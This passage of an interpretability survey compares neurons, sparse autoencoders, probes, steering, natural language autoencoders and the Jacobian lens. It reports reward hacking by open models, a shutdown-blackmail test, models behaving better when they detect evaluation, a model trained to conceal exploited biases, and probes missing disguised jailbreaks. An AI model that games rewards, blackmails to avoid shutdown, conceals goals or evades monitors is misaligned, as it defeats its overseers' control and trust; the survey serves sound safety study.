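The group also questioned whether the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is good evidence about neurons in general. That model has a shared expert that is always active, in addition to the experts that the router chooses for each token, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the percentage of neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, but still required keeping 12% of them.

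The router may make neurons look simpler than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to brackets in computer code and to dates in history books. If the router sends only code to that neuron's expert, researchers will see the neuron respond only to brackets. In two mixtures of experts, the group sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. The group concluded that much of the neurons' apparent simplicity came from sorting the tokens. It has not run this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

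Routing doesn't make the result false, because if the neuron never receives history books in normal use, its response to dates has no effect on the model. But the explanation is then incomplete unless it also describes the router, and the result may not apply to dense models. Cammarata reports that dense models and mixtures of experts look roughly similar, which is some evidence that routing doesn't have a large effect.

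### What counts as one job

The claim that most neurons have one job depends on how broad a job can be. Cammarata acknowledges this, and says the 90% figure changes with how one treats weak activations and closely related idioms in two languages. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

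A broad enough description can fit almost any two things, so researchers need to check it on new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to other objects with that shape. If it responds only to cats and cars, someone came up with "V shape" afterwards to fit those two cases. Tigges and colleagues' tests help expose descriptions that are too broad, because such descriptions predict activations that don't occur.

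Weak activations are a more serious problem. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations, and the neurons' descriptions are most accurate there. The activations in between have little effect individually, but removing the weakest ones together caused the 2.9% rise in loss. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if weak activations mattered a great deal in a few unusual situations.

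*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the neuron experiments on prompts that contain gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or attempts to bypass its safety training. A neuron description that works on ordinary text could fail on such prompts. This matters for safety because developers most need to predict a model's behaviour on these prompts.

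Interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list cases involving probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues use random directions in the trained model as a baseline. Running their agents on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the descriptions' accuracy comes from patterns in the text.

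### From readable neurons to a readable network

Most of the criticism of Cammarata's essay is about its implications. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports three more responses. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

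These objections can be right even if every neuron has one clear function. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and a list of what each neuron detects doesn't show how later layers respond to each combination. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention heads, which were the largest gap in attribution graphs too.

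The essay has nevertheless attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The 23-model study measured only how many neurons a model needs, not how many functions each one has. A planned follow-up by the same group would test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons. To learn whether size makes neurons easier to interpret, researchers would need to run the same description tests on every model in a family such as Gemma 3, with the same agents, texts and treatment of weak activations.

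## Do these methods beat simpler ones on practical tasks?

A feature or neuron can have a clear meaning and still not help with a practical task. Researchers test usefulness by comparing an interpretability method with a simpler baseline on the same task. The task may be detection, such as recognising requests for help with a crime, or steering, which means changing what the model writes, for example by adding a direction to its activations. The usual baseline for detection is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. For steering, it is a prompt, since someone who wants a poem about baseball can ask for one.

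In 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, using models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders usually did worse. Linear probes detected properties well in the same experiments, and Google has since put probes into production.

### Detecting properties in 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected autoencoders to help when training data was poor, because a probe that chooses among meaningful features should be harder to mislead. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B:

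1. They ran the model on labelled texts and recorded the activations at the last token.
2. For the autoencoder probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between "yes" and "no" texts and fitted a linear classifier to them.
3. For the baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations themselves.
4. They chose the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

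The last step prevents a misleading result. With many autoencoders to try, one will probably beat the baselines on the test data by luck, but a real user has to choose one before seeing that data. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers also tested harder conditions, in which they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The core results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

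Autoencoder probes also often did worse than the baseline when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages, but other features may not.

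An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoder features on one dataset, using each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that also used the whole text, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

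### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. For each layer studied, it used 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that respond to words instead of meanings.

The steering test measured whether each method could make the model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

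The table averages the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference in means | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
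| Autoencoder feature chosen using examples | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | – |

Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It takes the average activation on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

Much of the autoencoders' failure at detection came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection AUC rose to 0.92, though counting words did about as well. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes steered even worse than autoencoder features, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

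Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders can steer much better with well-chosen features. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained behind prompting.

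This comparison probably favors the autoencoder, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts rather than the simpler tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering as more useful for research than for production, because it tests whether a feature has the effect its label implies.

### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

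In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intent, a task that matters directly to developers. Some of these users wrote jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from those in training, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

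A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and 0.999 on new kinds. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The reconstruction error explains part of this result. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. The lost information mattered more on new prompts, and a test on familiar prompts alone would not have shown this.

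Another possibility is that harmful intent doesn't correspond to a small set of features, even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary may also have captured the wrong features, and standard quality measures don't rule this out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

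### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Autoencoders could do better on a frontier model for at least two reasons. Laboratories can train much larger dictionaries than the ones in these studies, which had at most about 1 million features. Larger models may also represent concepts more generally. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, so the "living room" failure might be less common in larger models.

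Autoencoder dictionary size made little difference in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. The baselines can also improve with model size. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose by half between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, while the scores for autoencoder steering hardly changed. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that autoencoders catch up.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in a larger model, one with 70 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues note that linear probes beat autoencoder probes there as well. The negative results give reason to doubt that autoencoders would be the better detectors on a frontier model, but they don't settle the question.

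### Finding properties that nobody has labelled

A fairer test for autoencoders may be whether they reveal something researchers did not know to look for. All the detection tests above supplied labelled examples, which a linear probe needs and an autoencoder doesn't, so they tested a task that suits probes.

Autoencoders did help researchers find unexpected problems in the datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score depended partly on a dataset that the autoencoder had helped them clean.

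Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found apparent labelling errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but seemed ungrammatical. They then used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority vote considerably more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels did.

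The researchers could also find such problems without an autoencoder. A linear probe identified many of the mislabelled CoLA sentences. In another dataset, an autoencoder feature separated human from AI writing by responding to punctuation, since the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers reached the same conclusion by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading what activated it most. The autoencoder still has practical advantages, since it separates several properties at once and public tools already describe many of its features.

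Auditing games are a harder test of discovery, in which investigators try to find a hidden flaw that researchers have trained into a model. Smith and colleagues see signs that autoencoders may be useful for auditing and for generating hypotheses about what distinguishes groups of labelled texts. But semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline in an auditing game run by Anthropic researchers. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours, without needing to train a dictionary. The case for autoencoders is therefore stronger for discovery than for detection, but simple methods compete in discovery too.

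### Probes in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Researchers have long used probes on models of different sizes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used them to look for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each sparse probe could use at most k neurons, with k ranging from 1 to 256. If a probe with one neuron works almost as well as one with many, the model's representation of the property is concentrated in few neurons.

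On average, larger models represented properties in fewer neurons. This was true of programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech hardly changed. Other properties may split across more neurons as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A probe limited to one neuron would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

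Finding a neuron in a larger model also reveals less about the whole model. Ablating one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

A high score can also mislead when the test contains too few near misses. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in a balanced test, yet less than half of its activations in the raw data were on paper titles. Most of the rest were on section headings. Monitoring a production model has the same problem, because harmless requests are far more varied and numerous than harmful ones.

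### Probes in production at Google

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained them on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and some conversations, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares three of their probes with a separate copy of the model that reads each prompt and judges it:

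| | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
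| Conversations that escalate | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by an AI model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose tokens in the harmful request score +10 and all others −1. With 100 tokens of each kind, the average is 4.5. With the same 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

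Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this problem but raises more false alarms on long prompts, which contain more harmless passages that could score highly by accident. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

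If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% means about 70 false alarms for every attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error score than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The score gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The error estimates had large uncertainty, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

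Google used these findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is strong evidence that probes remain practical and useful at frontier scale, but a probe that works on a small test set may not work in production. The simple design that scored almost perfectly on the harmful-intent test on Gemma failed on long prompts. The improved probes still missed more than a quarter of escalating attacks, and they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

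### Monitoring for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this behaviour. The researchers studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. They counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts on three common tests of AI agents, using a broad definition that includes copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests.

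Researchers used difference in means on simple artificial code examples to find a direction for reward hacking. To check what it represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described computer makers who design processors to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use. These texts have little in common with the training examples except gaming a measure, which suggests that the direction does not just detect a certain kind of code.

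Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that another language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. A fair comparison of the two monitors needs equal false-positive rates, because a monitor that flagged every attempt would also catch those cases. The result does show that one of the simplest interpretability methods works on Kimi K3, which has 40,000 times as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model.

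Researchers have also begun to use probes during model training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adapts a probe design from the Gemini work and compares it with language-model judges. The probe is trained on data from outside the environment it monitors, and its threshold is set to flag 5% of honest attempts in the validation data.

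### The move to pragmatic interpretability

Partly because of these negative results, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that their team would give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, convincing wins over baselines should have been easier to achieve, though they did not consider the method useless.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the team in December 2025, went further and described a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of highly capable AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for those problems. It recommends that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop something more complex only if these fail.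 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had by then become doubtful about completely understanding models. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, whereas seeing the mechanism can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Seeing the mechanism matters most when different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that is hiding its aims may behave just like one that is not. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers judge whether it will work on a future model.

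Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads with 64 channels each, for a total of 1,664 channels. Gao and colleagues trained new models with very few connections, and could explain behaviours of similar complexity in them with about six channels and neurons. These models were built to be interpretable, so the result doesn't show that researchers could find such simple circuits in an existing model. Gao accepts that this approach cannot scale to frontier models, but hopes that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

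One commenter on the essay doubts that any person could understand a large model completely, because it contains too much detail. Approximate explanations are also unreliable, because models have backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods also have a limit. Using a probe's signal to improve a model makes the model more likely to hide what the probe detects, especially when the probe helps determine the training reward.

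Other critics object to judging research by its immediate usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that requiring methods to beat baselines will select for those that score well, whether or not they explain anything.

The comparisons with baselines can't settle this dispute. They show that autoencoders aren't worth using to detect properties that people can already label, which is a strong reason to use probes instead. But Gao wants to answer questions for which nobody has reliable labels, such as whether a well-behaved model is scheming. The ambitious approach has not succeeded so far either. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers have devised.

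## What do laboratories use on their frontier models now?

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic has turned towards simpler methods. Its researchers developed attribution graphs, but it now also examines its models with steering vectors and two newer methods that express activations in words: natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. The first paper on each of these newer methods reported results from Anthropic's own closed production models. Researchers are now testing those findings on open models, the reverse of the usual order.

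### From one prediction to a long task

Most earlier methods, including attribution graphs, explain a single prediction. But frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They also work as agents, running code and searching the web over many steps to finish a task.

Suppose an agent deletes a file after writing 50,000 tokens. A graph for the token that names the file may show only that an earlier sentence proposed deleting it. To explain that sentence, researchers would need graphs for its tokens, and so on back through the transcript. The text is part of the mechanism behind the deletion, because everything the model writes becomes input to its later steps.

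In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues introduced a method that analyses a model's written reasoning sentence by sentence. To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue many times. They then compared the final answers after the original sentence with those after sentences that had a different meaning. A few sentences, which they called thought anchors, had an outsized influence on what followed. In these, the model typically made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. The experiments used maths problems and open models much smaller than a frontier model.

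Laboratories can also summarise activations over longer stretches of text. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presents sparse autoencoders for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

Thought anchors can only explain reasoning that the model writes down. Much of Anthropic's recent work concerns what a model represents but doesn't write, especially during safety tests.

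### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because of this awareness may behave worse in real use.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and used steering to investigate it. The procedure was simple:

1. Write two prompts that differ in whether they describe a test.
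2. Record the model's activations on both and subtract one set from the other. The result is a direction for evaluation awareness.
3. Run the safety tests again while subtracting this direction from the activations.
4. Compare the model's behaviour with and without the change.

Suppressing evaluation awareness made Sonnet misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour there depended partly on recognising the test. But steering can disrupt a model in general, so researchers also need to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size as a control.

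In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda describes this work as an influential case study. The difference in activations on a single pair of prompts worked, so the researchers did not need to train a dictionary. This agrees with the AxBench results on much smaller models, where difference in means steered better than sparse autoencoder features.

### Natural language autoencoders

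A steering vector helps only when researchers already know which concept to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require them to know this in advance. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text.

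The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an activation h from one layer of the model under study.
2. Insert h into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, in place of a word's vector. The verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the explanation to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
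4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

This training signal rewards neither truth nor readability, so the two copies could develop a code that produces good reconstructions but means nothing to a person. To make this less likely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In some early runs without this step, the explanations became garbled even though reconstruction improved.

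They also tested whether the explanations contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mainly on what the explanations mean.

The explanations accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training on summaries, and 60 to 80% by the end of training. The 20 to 40% left unexplained is similar to the figures for sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but the studies examined different layers and prepared the activations differently.

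### Results on three Claude models

The researchers trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested each on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from an activation. Performance improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

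Opus 4.6 had the worst reconstruction of the three models but the best results on four of the five tasks, so explanations can be more informative even when the share of explained variance is lower. The three training runs differed in length and computing power, so we can't tell from them how the method changes with model size.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to test whether an older finding recurs in Opus 4.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet, and the explanations for Opus 4.6 at the line break pointed to the same plan. The researchers edited an explanation to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Opus's activations.

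When the steering was strong enough, the lines stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where researchers had previously located planning. So there is good evidence that Opus plans its rhymes, but the researchers have located the plan less precisely than in Haiku.

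Other cases came from checks before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the explanations referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

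In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The newer method's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers tested this hypothesis with the older method, an attribution graph, and the graph supported it.

### Evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention

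In one Anthropic test, a model can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined in one run, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation at each and used another model to check whether the explanations mentioned a test. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 did. Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so they checked whether their measure changed when evaluation awareness should change.

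This rule is sensitive, but false alarms accumulate. If the procedure wrongly flagged 0.1% of explanations, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In a comparison set of 50 real coding sessions, the procedure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary use of its Claude website.

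On all six evaluations in one experiment, the measure rose when the researchers steered Opus towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. In another experiment, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

These results support using the method to compare tests or models. The 26% figure is not an estimate of how often Opus recognises a programming benchmark, because it depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it detected evaluation awareness less often than reading the model's output did. The sample often left out the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and explanations from tokens next to that passage did not reveal evaluation awareness either.

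### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often invent details about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation had the right subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the original text and found several patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.
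- Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.
- The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful.

Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and the patterns above may not apply to those. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and test the resulting hypotheses with other methods.

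The opposite error is also possible. A model trained to react to a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even though a method that works directly on activations could detect it.

### A hidden-goal audit

An auditing benchmark tested whether the explanations help with a complete investigation. The target, like the model in the earlier attribution-graph study, was a version of Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed biases in the models that score its answers. Its pretraining data included documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper listing 52 such biases. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

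The investigator was an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, search the training data or use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. To succeed, it had to discover that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon; finding a biased behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

| Tools available to the agent | What the new method added |
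|---|---|
| No training data | It let the agent find the root cause in some runs |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because searching the data already worked well |
| All the training data | A higher success rate |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases but none that linked them to the models that score answers. This time, the researchers trained both tools only on general text, without documents about the biases, which made the test more like a real audit.

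The new method still had one advantage: its two language models started as copies of the target, so they had already learned about the fictional paper. A laboratory could legitimately do the same with its own model, but the method may be drawing out knowledge that the copy can already express. The choice of layer also mattered, as a version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them.

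The benchmark covers one target with one kind of hidden goal. It shows that natural language autoencoders can reveal something that sparse autoencoders missed, but not how often this would happen in models with unknown flaws.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which doesn't rely on a second language model to write explanations. It gives each activation a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

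A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the stream at the final layer. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all tokens t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

They then convert an activation h into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final residual stream into logits, and norm is the scaling just before it. If J were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens, an older method that decodes every layer as if it were the last. Averaging corrects for how representations change between layers.

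Averaging over prompts also separates what a direction represents from its use in one context. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "8" by 2.0 in one prompt out of 100, a question about how many legs a spider has, and raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in half the prompts. The average increases are 0.02 for "8" and 0.25 for "spider", so "spider" ranks higher.

The central experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of two directions in the activation. In simplified form, with made-up amounts:

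before: h = 3.0 × spider + 0.2 × ant + everything else

after: h = 0.2 × spider + 3.0 × ant + everything else

The model's answer changed to "6". This resembles the earlier experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers did not have to train a dictionary or group features by hand.

On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping spiders for ants took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

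A different test gave weaker results. The researchers replaced a concept such as France with another in 16 kinds of question, including questions about a country's capital and language. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words.

### A small part of the activation with large effects

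The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few lens directions can represent. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer, so by the usual measure of coverage, the lens explains much less of an activation than a sparse autoencoder does.

To find out what this small part contributes, they obtained representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately in two kinds of task. In one, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions.

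| What the researchers swapped | Named item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance of the concepts in the first task and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. The remainder had some effect on the two-step questions, but mostly by changing the J-space component at later layers. A method can therefore explain little of the variance and still find the part of an activation that matters for a particular behaviour.

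The lens captures information the model uses for some kinds of behaviour but not others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and a question about it, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations on the question's tokens. The model then said the passage was in French, and it named a French author when asked for a famous writer in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must use other information about the language for that task.

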